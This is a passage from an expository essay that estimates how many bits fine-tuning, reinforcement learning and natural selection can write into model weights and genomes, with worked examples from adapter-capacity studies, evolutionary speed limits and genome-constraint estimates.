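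After 64,000 steps, a rank-16 adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on a pretrained model but only 0.71 on a frozen copy with random weights. The gap came from the scale of the random network's output layer, so it isn't evidence that an adapter needs a pretrained model underneath it. The random network could give one token a score of at most about 3.8 while the other 2,047 scores stayed near zero, so no token could have a probability above about 2%. At that probability, the adapter can store only about half of the 11 bits in each token.

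After the experimenters added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter on the random network stored 3.23 bits per parameter and the adapter on the pretrained model stored 2.96. Pretraining therefore does not increase the amount of arbitrary data an adapter can store.

A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of incompressible data. Ordinary fine-tuning may store far less.

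### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Some fine-tuning teaches a model something new, and some only elicits an ability it already has, for example by showing it what kind of answer to give. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start at the same score and both improve with training.

*Bits That Count* (2026) uses excess description length (EDL), a measure computed from the loss curve that counts only information useful on new examples, to distinguish eliciting an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. The experiments cover several model families and sizes, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough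 to reach a large fraction of a model's best performance.

Donoway and colleagues explain how so little information can be enough. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of reply is correct for the task. If a model has eight equally likely ways to treat a question and one of them works, identifying it takes 3 bits.

Teaching a skill also has to supply its content. Donoway and colleagues consider a skill that works only after the model has trained on all its components. If there are 1,000 components and each example contains one at random, covering them all takes about 7,500 examples on average. The EDL per example rises as coverage grows, as it did for the rarely repeated facts in the loss-curve count. With eliciting, the EDL per example should fall from the start, because the first few examples provide almost all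 the useful information.

*Bits That Count* reports controlled experiments in which fine-tuning produced different EDL patterns depending on whether the model already had the relevant knowledge. Comparing these patterns requires a fixed training recipe, because EDL also depends on the optimiser. The distinction matters for safety testing because someone with very little data could unlock a dangerous ability that a model already has.

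*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much of the gain from full fine-tuning can be recovered by training a limited number of parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gain, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits and 10,000 take 160,000, plus a short seed to record which parameters were chosen.

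*Bits That Count* uses EDL to estimate the maximum amount of useful information that training can put into a given number of parameters, and uses this estimate to predict when a LoRA adapter will do worse than full fine-tuning.

### How many bits the new behavior needs

Compressing a trained adapter shows how much of it the new behavior depends on. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, train an adapter once, save it at many levels of compression, load each version back into the frozen model and measure the loss on held-out examples. The share of the gain that survives at size r is

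Retain(r) = (L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L_raw),

where L₀ is the loss of the frozen model, L_r is the loss with the compressed adapter and L_raw is the loss with the original adapter. If fine-tuning lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.0 and the compressed version reaches 1.08, it retains 92% of the gain. The behavioral rate R* is the smallest size that retains at least 90%. David and colleagues express it as bits of file per number in the uncompressed adapter.

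Closeness to the original weights was a poor guide to how much of the gain from training survived compression. For an adapter trained on math problems, one code rounded every row of numbers in the same way, and another distributed its bits to minimize the error in the weights. Near 1 bit per number, the error-minimizing code had the lower relative error, 0.54 against 0.56, but it retained only 3% of the gain, while the uniform code retained 86%. The error-minimizing code had saved bits by deleting whole rows that contributed little to the error but strongly affected the model's behavior. The curvature formulas predict that an error of a given size harms performance far more in some directions than in others.

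The rate was higher when the adapter trained on more distinct examples for the same number of steps. It also depended on the frozen model. David and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on the same three datasets. Tagging items in financial reports had the lowest rate on six of them, but math had a lower rate on Qwen2.5-7B. Preserving the math gain took 0.41 bits per number on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model. For a rank-16 adapter with 40 million numbers, those rates come to about 16 million and 41 million bits.

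No simple property of the dataset explained these differences. Before training, David and colleagues tried to predict the rate from the gradients that the examples produce in the frozen model, using a log-determinant like the one in the curvature formula. Their prediction ranked the datasets well on Mistral-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and less well on Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.59. On three further sets of tests, the correlations were between −0.4 and 0.1.

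A rule that uses the finished adapter worked much better:

R* ≈ α₉₀ / γ.

Here α₉₀ is the smallest fraction of its size to which the whole update can shrink and still keep 90% of its gain, and γ is the fraction of the update's strength that remains after coding each number in 1 bit. If an update can shrink to 0.3 of its size and 1-bit coding keeps 0.6 of its strength, the rule gives 0.5 bits per number. On 42 adapters from five models not used to choose the rule, the typical error was 0.068 bits per number. David and colleagues had already measured the rates for these adapters before writing down the rule, so the rule still needs a test on new adapters.

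Like any compressed size, R* is only an upper limit on the bits the behavior needs. It also depends on the 90% threshold, and for a model that gains little from fine-tuning, 90% of the gain may be a very small improvement.

### Adapters that improve when compressed

Some of the bits in an adapter can be harmful. David and colleagues trained adapters on math questions that had the right final answers but worked solutions taken from other questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% without an adapter and 23.7% with one trained this way. Heavily compressing the adapter raised the score to 82.9%. Models from the Mistral and Llama families also recovered.

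Using more bits could make the result worse. When the researchers kept only the strongest direction of the update in each matrix, the model scored 81.4% with 1 bit per number and 39.6% with 16 bits. Much of this gap, but not all of it, arose because 1-bit coding shrinks the update, and scaling down the 16-bit version recovered most of the accuracy. Across models, the strongest directions tended to reduce accuracy, the middle ones improved it, and the weakest had little effect, so removing or shrinking the strongest directions helped more than it hurt.

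On harder math problems, the compressed adapter trained on corrupted data kept 97% of the frozen model's accuracy, compared with 44% for an adapter trained on correct solutions. David and colleagues corrupted the data deliberately and leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning mistakes have the same structure.

### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of written answers. In the policy-gradient methods common for language models, the model generates several attempts at a problem, called episodes, and a program scores each one, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

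A written solution gives the model a target at every token. Thinking Machines Lab puts the usual loss on fine-tuning data at about 1 bit per token, so a 2,000-token solution can transmit about 2,000 bits. If the model instead generates 2,000 tokens and receives a right-or-wrong score, the score can transmit only about 1 bit, and generating the attempt also takes computation. A post from the Dwarkesh Podcast calculates the bits learned per arithmetic operation as samples per operation times bits per sample, and notes that reinforcement learning does worse on both.

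Thinking Machines Lab derives the limit from the form of the update, G = S × A. S is the gradient of the log-probability of the generated tokens. A, the advantage, is the score minus the group's average. Let R be the unknown rule that decides the scores. Then, given the model and everything that has happened in training so far,

I(G; R) ≤ I(S, A; R) = I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A).

G is calculated from S and A, so it can't contain more information about R than S and A do together. The model generated its attempt without access to R, so S by itself contains no information about R. All the information therefore comes from A, and it can't exceed A's entropy.

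Thinking Machines Lab's experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives 320,000 bits at 1 bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters and could hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Those 5.3 million attempts give at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

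Its experiments were consistent with this argument. In reinforcement learning on MATH and GSM8K, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within noise. On DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, the learning curves were almost identical at every rank. But in supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, as if they had run out of room. These results don't establish how many bits reinforcement learning wrote, because the rank-1 adapter had room for about 19 times the estimate for MATH.

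### Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller updates. Its method expands a few trained numbers into a change across the whole network, using fixed random matrices and the main directions of each frozen weight matrix. With reinforcement learning on GSM8K, training 13 numbers brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% accuracy, and training 120 brought it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% and 84% with the same 13 and 120 numbers, and worked best with at least a million.

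Their explanation is that nothing in a written solution marks which tokens matter, so supervised training also has to store the wording and other irrelevant details. In reinforcement learning, features that earn a reward recur across many fresh attempts, while irrelevant features vary and their effects on the weights tend to cancel out.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues write that the model's accuracy on GSM8K before training was 76%, but their table of results from training on harder problems lists 88.2%, with 76.0% for a smaller model. If 88.2% is right, training 13 numbers on the harder problems adds only 3.6 points. The gain is clearer across all six sets of math problems in the table, where average accuracy rises from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with full training. The starting and full-training figures come from another group's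 experiments.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take 208 bits, which is too few to teach a model much mathematics. Most of the ability must have been in the frozen weights already, so training seems to have elicited it. Larger models also needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance. Choosing Qwen may have helped, since its developers had included pretraining data that improves its math. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its MATH and GSM8K experiments for that reason.

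A small adapter may have enough capacity and still be hard to train. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with few parameters often gives poor results because the reward is sparse. Its researchers first train a model without limiting the number of parameters, then train a small adapter to imitate it token by token.

### What the scores can convey

A right-or-wrong score conveys at most one bit on average, and it reaches that maximum only when both results are equally likely. The score conveys 0.47 bits if the chance of success is 10%, 0.08 bits if it is 1%, and nothing if the model never succeeds.

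In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, the blogger bledden ran 60 small experiments on memorising a random number. As predicted, models needed far more attempts when they received only scores than when they received the number itself.

For problems with a single right answer, the limit is much lower than one bit per attempt. Two attempts with the same answer get the same score, so the repeat adds no information. After 32 attempts at one problem, the scores can show at most which of 32 different answers was right, or that none was. These 33 possibilities amount to 5.04 bits. The table applies this limit to the three runs, assuming that every problem has one right answer.

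| Run | Attempts | Limit at 1 bit per attempt | Limit with one right answer per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 32 attempts per problem | 320,000 | 320,000 bits | 50,000 bits |
| GSM8K with 13 parameters, 12 attempts per problem | 90,000 | 90,000 bits | 28,000 bits |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 16 attempts per question | 5.3 million | 5.3 million bits | 1.4 million bits |

A score with B possible values can convey up to log₂ B bits, so richer scores raise the limit. If ten tests check a program, reporting the number passed conveys at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, while reporting each result separately conveys up to 10 bits. Scoring every step of a solution as right or wrong allows up to 1 bit per step. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the one-bit argument may apply only to policy-gradient methods, because a model trained to predict the consequences of its actions could learn much more from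 each episode.

Subtracting the group's average from each score makes every advantage in a group of 16 depend on the other 15 scores too, so its entropy can exceed 1 bit. The group as a whole still provides at most 16 bits, because all the advantages are computed from 16 right-or-wrong scores.

The scores also put an upper limit on the description length of the final weights, as the encoded labels do in prequential coding. A receiver who has the pretrained model, the problems, the training recipe and the random seed can generate the same attempts, and needs only the scores to repeat every update. For the MATH run, about 320,000 bits are therefore enough to specify the final weights, even if training changed all eight billion of them. This requires the receiver's computer to do the arithmetic exactly as the original one did.

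If the random seed isn't known, the weights can contain information unrelated to the task. Suppose a model can phrase a correct answer in 1,024 equally likely ways, and one attempt succeeds while the rest of its group fails. The update makes that exact wording more likely. Comparing the weights before and after might reveal the wording, which is 10 bits, but those bits came from the model's random choices. The score provided at most 1 bit about the task. If every attempt in the group succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the group doesn't change the weights.

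### What the weights keep

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a policy-gradient method, by training the same rank-4 adapter separately with each on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. The model solved 77% of new problems before training and about 94% after either method. The paper counts stored bits by measuring how much better the adapter predicted its training answers than new ones, then subtracting the same measurement for adapters trained on other problems. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and GRPO stored about 57.

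GRPO could store some of its training answers because the model already produced most of them. A model that gives the right answer half the time is missing only 1 bit about that answer, and a score can supply it. The 57 bits average about 0.03 bits per problem.

The difference was much larger for information that the model could not guess. In another task, the experimenters planted secrets among the training questions, such as a random two-digit code for a fictional user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in eight-digit numbers. GRPO stored none of either. It never generated any of the eight-digit numbers, so the scores could not be used to work out which numbers were correct.

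The fine-tuned model sometimes generated a two-digit code. One secret came up in 10 of 1,536 attempts, and a single correct attempt was enough to identify all 6.6 bits of it. But the secret's code length fell by only 0.48 bits and stayed above the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess, so the adapter had stored nothing by the capacity measure.

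## How fast natural selection writes information into genomes

Natural selection, like reinforcement learning, works only from results. Organisms differ, and those that leave more offspring pass on more copies of their genes. Since the 1950s, biologists' estimates of how much information this can add to a genome in one generation have ranged from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits.

### Populations, genotypes and phenotypes

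Hledík and colleagues measure genetic information as the KL divergence between the distributions that evolve with and without selection. They apply this measure to the state of a whole population (the frequency of every genotype in it), the genotype of one individual drawn at random, and that individual's phenotype (its observable traits).

Suppose a gene has two versions, or alleles, that are equally common without selection, and that selection raises the chance of drawing the better one to 90%. The genotype then holds 0.53 bits of information. If the better allele makes an animal large in 80% of cases and the other does so in 20%, selection raises the share of large animals from 50% to 74%, so the phenotype holds 0.17 bits. The population can hold more information than the genotype. For example, selection may keep both alleles equally common when chance would have eliminated one of them.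 A randomly drawn allele is then still equally likely to be either one, so the genotype holds no information, but the population does because chance alone would rarely produce its state.

The phenotype never contains more information than the genotype, and the genotype never contains more than the population, so an upper limit on the population's information applies to all three. This ordering also helps with measurement. There are far too many possible genomes to estimate a probability for each, but the distribution of a single trait is much easier to estimate, and it gives a lower limit on the information in the genome.

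### The fate of one beneficial mutation

Suppose a beneficial mutation appears in one of 1,000 organisms that each carry one copy of every gene, and that it either spreads to the whole population (fixes) or disappears before another mutation interferes. Without selection, it would fix with probability 0.001, because random differences in who reproduces (genetic drift) eventually leave one of the 1,000 original copies as the ancestor of all later ones, and each is equally likely to be that copy. A 1% reproductive advantage raises the probability to about 0.02.

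For a population of size N and a fixation probability f, the formula of Hledík and colleagues is

D = f log₂(Nf) + (1 − f) log₂[N(1 − f)/(N − 1)].

A fixation is 20 times as likely with selection as without, so it counts for log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. A loss is slightly less likely with selection, so it counts for −0.028 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.02 × 4.3 − 0.98 × 0.028, or about 0.06 bits per mutation. One in 50 such mutations fixes on average, and the 50 together add about 3 bits.

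A fixation can count for at most log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits, and only if selection makes it certain.

### Limits of about one bit per generation

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the total loss of fitness, summed over generations, when a population replaces one allele with a better one. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post by Fruit of Preterition, gives a short derivation. Let p be the frequency of the better allele and s its advantage. In each generation, the population's average fitness is lower than it would be if everyone carried the better allele, by a fraction of about s(1 − p), called the genetic load. In the same generation p rises by about sp(1 − p), so the load per unit of increase in p is 1/p. Integrating this from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives a total load of −ln p₀.

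The total load an allele causes as it spreads does not depend on its advantage s. An allele that starts at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 with an advantage of 1% causes a load of about 1% at first and takes roughly 1,400 generations to spread. With an advantage of 10%, the load starts about ten times higher and lasts a tenth as long. In both cases the load adds up to 6.9, meaning that the missing offspring total 6.9 times the population. This equals 6.9 nats, or log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

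Haldane estimated that replacing one allele typically takes selective deaths equal to about 30 times the population size. He concluded that a population that can sustain losing 10% of each generation to selection replaces about one allele every 300 generations. Fruit of Preterition gives this as the rate observed in mammals, but it is a limit Haldane calculated. DNA turned out to change much faster, which led the geneticist Motoo Kimura to argue in 1968 that most of the changes must be neutral.

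Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, had already turned the cost into a rate of information gain. He defined the genetic information in an organism as minus the logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. The cost of a replacement is also minus the logarithm of a probability, so dividing the load in each generation by ln 2 gives the bits gained. Kimura derived a load of 0.199 from the hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates to minimize the total load, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained about 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago, which is consistent with roughly one generation a year.

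Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends a limit he derived in 1995. He measures information by how narrowly a species' traits are distributed. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species with equal numbers of blue and brown eyes. Halving the spread of body weight also adds one bit. If each pair of parents has n offspring, two of which survive in a stable population, the long-run gain is at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen.

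The limit can fail for short periods. If moles lost their eyes through one genetic switch but kept the other genes for building them, their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations. Over long periods, Worden thinks the limit is quite informative about brains. Animals have had brains for about 100 million generations, so at a tenth of a bit per generation, the brain's design would contain at most 10 million bits. The human brain has been expanding for two million years, or roughly 100,000 generations. Even a full bit per generation would add only 1% to those 10 million bits, so he argues that language must rely mostly on abilities that other primates already had.

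*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) estimates the same limit for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation. The limit applies to the whole gene pool, so all genes under selection share that bit. If one mutation gives 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more, animals with only the first will often outreproduce animals with only the second, which slows the spread of the weaker mutation.

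### What recombination adds

The physicist David MacKay had reached a very different result in 1999. His model has a genome of G sites, each in a good or a bad state, and an organism's fitness is its number of good sites. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genomes in their offspring (recombination), it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation.

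With 100 million sites in random states, organisms have 50 million good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Removing the worse half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 4,000 sites. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' sites, which restores most of the variation, so the next round of selection can raise the average again. Without recombination, the population soon consists of near copies of its best member, and further gains depend on new mutations. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (2024) credits MacKay with showing that sex lets a species gain information faster than asexual reproduction does.

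Worden rejects the model for two reasons. He thinks counting good sites as bits is meaningless because it assumes an observer who already knows which states are good. He also thinks fitness does not add up site by site, because a protein's shape depends on its whole sequence, a chain of reactions fails if one enzyme fails, and an eye needs many parts that fit together.

The KL definition partly supports the first objection. After one generation of selection in MacKay's model, the chance that any given site is good has risen from 0.5 to 0.50004. Over 100 million independent sites, this is about 0.46 bits, although the average organism has 4,000 more good sites. While the shift is small, the information grows as the square of the number of generations, reaching about 4,600 bits after 100 generations. If drift eliminated no good states and recombination kept the sites independent, all the sites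 would be good after roughly 20,000 generations, an average of 5,000 bits per generation. This is of the order of √G, so MacKay's rate is right when averaged over many generations but far too high for the first generation.

The second objection is strongest where one faulty part ruins the whole, as in a chain of enzymes, and matters less when many genes each have a small effect. If 1,000 sites each multiply fitness by 1.01, the logarithm of fitness is a sum of the sites' effects, and weak selection acts almost as it does in MacKay's model. MacKay claimed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes to an existing genome. Hledík and colleagues note that genetic surveys commonly find traits influenced by many sites with small effects.

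Worden also gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2%. At the start of a stage, one animal in 16 has the right features by chance, and these features take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. All ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. This rate counts only one organ. In a species with recombination, improvements elsewhere in the genome can spread at the same time and add more bits.

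### Population size times the cost of selection

In 2022, Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit that covers both results. It uses the cost of selection,

C = Σ x w log₂ w,

where x is the frequency of a genotype, w is its fitness relative to the population's average, and the sum runs over all genotypes. Without selection, each parent is a random draw in which a genotype has probability x. With selection, the probability is xw. C is the KL divergence between these two distributions, or the number of bits by which selection influences the choice of one parent.

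The proof follows the population through time:

1. A population of N offspring needs N draws of a parent, so in one generation selection changes the distribution of the next population by N × C bits. If each offspring has two parents and selection acts on both, there are twice as many draws and the total is 2N × C.
2. Adding these amounts over all generations gives the divergence between the population's whole history with selection and its history without.
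3. That divergence has two parts, one for the final state and one for the path that led to it. Neither can be negative, so the information in the final state is at most the sum over generations of N × C, or 2N × C with two selected parents.

For example, if half of a population has a 10% advantage over the other half, C is 0.0016 bits. A population of 1,000 asexual organisms can then gain at most 1.6 bits in that generation.

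The older limits were stricter because they treated evolution as deterministic, as if the population were infinite. In a finite population, drift will eventually fix one of the available alleles even without selection, so selection only needs to change the odds of which one. A slight bias repeated over many generations can do this with very little total selection. A deterministic population has no drift, so selection has to produce the whole change.

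The table shows the difference for one new mutation in a population of 1,000. The last column is the population size times the expected total cost of selection, from the mutation's appearance until it fixes or disappears.

| Advantage of the mutation | Chance of fixing | Average information gained (bits) | Limit from the cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0023 | 0.0009 | 0.00095 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.059 | 0.14 |
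| 10% | 0.18 | 1.1 | 12 |
| Only carriers reproduce | 1 | 10 | 10,000 |

If the mutation's advantage is 0.1%, the population gains about 95% of what the limit allows, or around 950 bits per bit of cost. If only carriers can reproduce, the mutation fixes in one generation, and the population gains 10 bits at a cost of 10 bits, which matches the older limits' rate of one bit per bit of cost. Selection this strong gains more information in total, but most of the cost goes into forcing the population along a very unlikely path to a state it could have reached at lower cost. Hledík's thesis *Genetic information and biological optimization* (2024) has an appendix on how drift breaks Worden's limit.

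The choice of cost measure widens the gap. When one organism in 1,000 has a 1% fitness advantage, the load is already about 1%, because load compares the average organism with the best one present. But the variance in fitness is only about one ten-millionth, and C is smaller still. Most of Haldane's total of 6.9 is load from the long period when the better allele was rare.

Fruit of Preterition derives a similar limit by treating selection as a noisy communication channel, in which fitness differences are the signal and drift is the noise. The capacity for one gene is about ½ ln(1 + NV) nats per generation, where V is the variance in the logarithm of fitness. For 1,000 organisms of which half have a 10% advantage, the capacity is 0.85 bits, compared with 1.6 from the bound. The derivation leaves out sex, but if recombination lets each gene act as a separate channel, spreading the same variance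 over 1,000 genes raises the total to 1.6 bits. In both calculations, many weakly selected genes carry more information for a given variance in fitness than a few strongly selected ones.

### Keeping information against mutation

Even in a population that has already adapted, selection requires some individuals to leave fewer offspring than others, so there may be a limit to how much information a genome can maintain.

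Yudkowsky tried to calculate the largest genome that mammals could maintain. He assumed that every harmful mutation eventually leads to one death, however mild its effect, because a milder mutation spreads to more animals before it kills one. Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million DNA letters in each generation. Assuming 1 bit of selection per generation, he concluded that they could maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. The results of a simulation he wrote to check the argument did not match it. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the number of letters a genome could maintain was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, rather than to its inverse as the argument predicted.

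In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky traces the failure to the assumption that each death removes only one mutation. Organisms with the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so one death can remove many. If organisms have M harmful mutations on average, recombination keeps the spread in that number at around √M. Removing the worse half in each generation lowers the average by about √M, which can balance √M new mutations per generation. A mutation rate per letter ten times lower therefore allows a genome a hundred times longer.

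Hledík and colleagues derive two limits for a gene with two alleles, a mutation rate of μ per generation and a population of N.

When selection is strong, it removes each harmful mutation as soon as it appears. Such mutations appear Nμ times per generation, and removing one uses about 1/(N ln 2) bits, so keeping the gene correct uses μ/ln 2 bits per generation. The gene holds 1 bit, so selection maintains (ln 2)/μ bits for each bit it uses per generation.

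Weak selection shifts the average frequency of the better allele from ½ to about ½ + Ns/2. The gene then holds N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits, at a cost of about Nμs²/(2 ln 2) per generation if mutations are rare. The ratio of bits to cost is therefore N/μ, whatever the strength of selection. With more frequent mutation, the ratio is N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)].

For a mutation rate of 1 in 100 million and a population of 10,000, the strong-selection limit is 69 million bits per bit of cost. The weak-selection limit is about a trillion, which is 14,000 times as high and far more than the 6 billion bits a human genome can store. In typical populations, genome length or some other factor therefore limits the information before the weak-selection limit does.

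### Breeding flies to send a message

Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, asks how much information a genome can hold with and without sexual reproduction. He imagines a prisoner called Alice who breeds fruit flies in her cell. She can choose which flies reproduce but can't edit their genes. After many generations she releases them, and Bob catches one, reads its genome and decodes her message. The most information she can send this way measures how much selection can put into one fly's genome.

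In Watkins's model, Alice picks an ideal genome of two-state sites, and in every generation she breeds the half of the flies that match it best. She can keep every site correct if more than half of the offspring have no new mutations, which is true for genomes of up to 0.69/u sites, where u is the mutation rate per site. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 690 sites, or 690 bits.

With sexual reproduction, much longer genomes can hold more information, even though mutation keeps each site only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Their capacity approaches 0.115/u² bits, or about 115,000 bits at the same mutation rate, if the population exceeds about 1/(4u), or 250 flies. This calculation assumes that each site in an offspring comes from a separately drawn parent. Capacity was somewhat lower in simulations with 500 genomes and two parents per offspring.

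Without sex, a genome can hold at most on the order of (ln N)/u bits, where N is the population size and u is the mutation rate. Each offspring copies a single parent, so the strongest possible selection is to breed the entire next generation from the fittest fly. Because the limit grows only with the logarithm of N, an asexual population would need a size exponential in 1/u to match what sexual flies achieve with 1/(4u) individuals, which is impossible at realistic mutation rates.

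### A simulation that held 88 bits

Hledík and colleagues tested the weak-selection limit in a simulated population of 40 organisms. Each organism had 1,000 genes, and each gene had a better and a worse allele. Every better allele raised fitness by 1%, and each allele mutated with a probability of 1 in 2,000 per generation. Each offspring had two parents, with fitter organisms more likely to be chosen, and inherited each gene at random from one of them.

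Organisms had around 670 better alleles on average, compared with about 500 without selection. The phenotype held 88 bits of information, but each gene held only 0.088 bits, with its better allele present about two-thirds of the time.

Maintaining these 88 bits took 0.0012 bits per generation, close to the minimum that the weak-selection formula predicts. Strong selection could have held the same amount of information by keeping 88 genes entirely correct, but that would have taken about 0.063 bits per generation, around 50 times as much.

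The advantage of weak selection shrinks when it acts on too many genes at once. In a version with 10,000 genes, the population maintained about as much information as 10,000 separate genes would, until the total cost reached about 0.1 bits per generation. Beyond that, alleles became more or less common partly because of which other alleles happened to be in the same organism. Extremely strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection because it removed useful variation. Populations without recombination maintained less information at every level of cost. But recombination can do harm when fitness depends on particular combinations of alleles, because it breaks them up.

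### Where the bound is loose

The simulation also shows that the 2022 bound can be far higher than the amount of information a genome holds. With 40 organisms and two selected parents, the bound allows a gain of 2 × 40 × 0.0012, or about 0.1 bits per generation. That is about 19,000 bits over the 200,000 generations that Hledík and colleagues recorded, but the population held only 88 bits at the end. Nearly all the selection went into replacing information that mutation removed, and the bound is calculated as if that selection could have added new information.

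Strong selection loosens the bound because much of it shapes the path the population takes rather than its final state. A strongly favoured allele spreads quickly, so partway through, the population is in a state that drift alone would hardly ever produce. Once the allele fixes or disappears, only that outcome still counts, and some of the information is lost. Selection that changes direction also loosens the bound, since the selection that builds an adaptation and the selection that undoes it both count towards the limit.

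Another bound uses fitness flux, the rate at which adaptation raises fitness. This bound falls to zero once the population stops adapting, so it is tighter than the cost bound late in adaptation and looser early on. Neither bound limits how much information a genome can maintain at a given cost of selection. Hledík and colleagues found no general limit on this, and they do not know whether any form of selection can maintain more than weak selection with recombination does.

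For humans, they calculate that the 2022 bound would allow 600 million bits, a tenth of what the genome can store, to accumulate in about a million generations. This assumes an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents and a selection cost of 0.03 bits per generation. They give the matching variance in fitness as 0.018, but their weak-selection formula gives 0.042. They think evolution probably didn't come close to this rate, because some of the selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier adaptations.

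## Genome, lifetime experience and synapses as three budgets

Natural selection writes information into genomes, and an embryo uses its genome to build a brain. After birth, experience keeps changing the brain, mostly at its synapses, the junctions where nerve cells (neurons) pass signals to each other. A person's knowledge therefore comes from both the genome and experience, and is stored in the brain. Adding estimates for the genome, memory and synapses together makes no sense, because the first two count stored information while the third measures how much could be stored.

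### The genome

The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which take 6 billion bits to store, but most of them can probably change without affecting survival. Geneticists look for the ones that matter by comparing species. Where two genomes are more alike than chance mutation would leave them, selection has probably been removing changes, and the sequence is said to be under constraint.

*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimates how much of the genome selection protects, using insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove letters. In sequence that doesn't matter, these mutations accumulate at random, so the distances between neighbouring ones follow a predictable curve. Pairs of mammal genomes contain many more long stretches without insertions or deletions than the curve predicts, and the estimate comes from this excess.

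By this method, humans and mice share about 69 million protected bases, or 2.2% of the human genome, and humans and horses share about 111 million. The shared amount shrinks as more neutral mutations separate two genomes, because regions gain and lose function over time. About half of the protected sequence that doesn't code for proteins has gained or lost that protection in the last 130 million years. Extrapolating to the present, Rands and colleagues estimate that selection now protects 8.2% of the human genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2% (220 to 286 million bases).

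Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species and found that at least 332 million bases in the human genome, or 10.7%, are constrained. Only 101 million bases showed significant constraint individually. Which bases count as constrained also depends on the species compared. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compares this strict set with an equally large set of bases constrained among 43 primates. Its reported overlap score implies that the two sets share a little under half of their bases.

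| Basis | Bases (millions) | Bits at 2 per base (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| All constrained bases (Christmas and colleagues) | at least 332 | 664 |
| Protected now (Rands and colleagues) | 220–286 | 440–572 |
| Significantly constrained single bases (Christmas and colleagues) | 101 | 202 |
| Protected in both humans and mice (Rands and colleagues) | 69 | 138 |

The total is therefore several hundred million bits, in the same range as Peck and Waxman's count of nearly 400 million sites. The total is a rough ceiling, because a stretch that can't tolerate insertions may still tolerate many letter changes, in which case its sites hold less than 2 bits each. Peck and Waxman's objection to site counts also applies, since selection may now preserve letters that it did not establish. Selection too weak to detect could raise the total, however. A hundredth of a bit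 at each of the remaining 2.7 billion sites would add 27 million bits.

Only part of this total concerns the brain. None of these studies divides constrained sequence by organ, and a clean division may be impossible because one gene can act in the brain and many other tissues. If a third of the constrained sequence affected the brain, the upper limit for the brain would be about 170 million bits. Worden's speed limit on evolution gave a much lower figure of 10 million bits.

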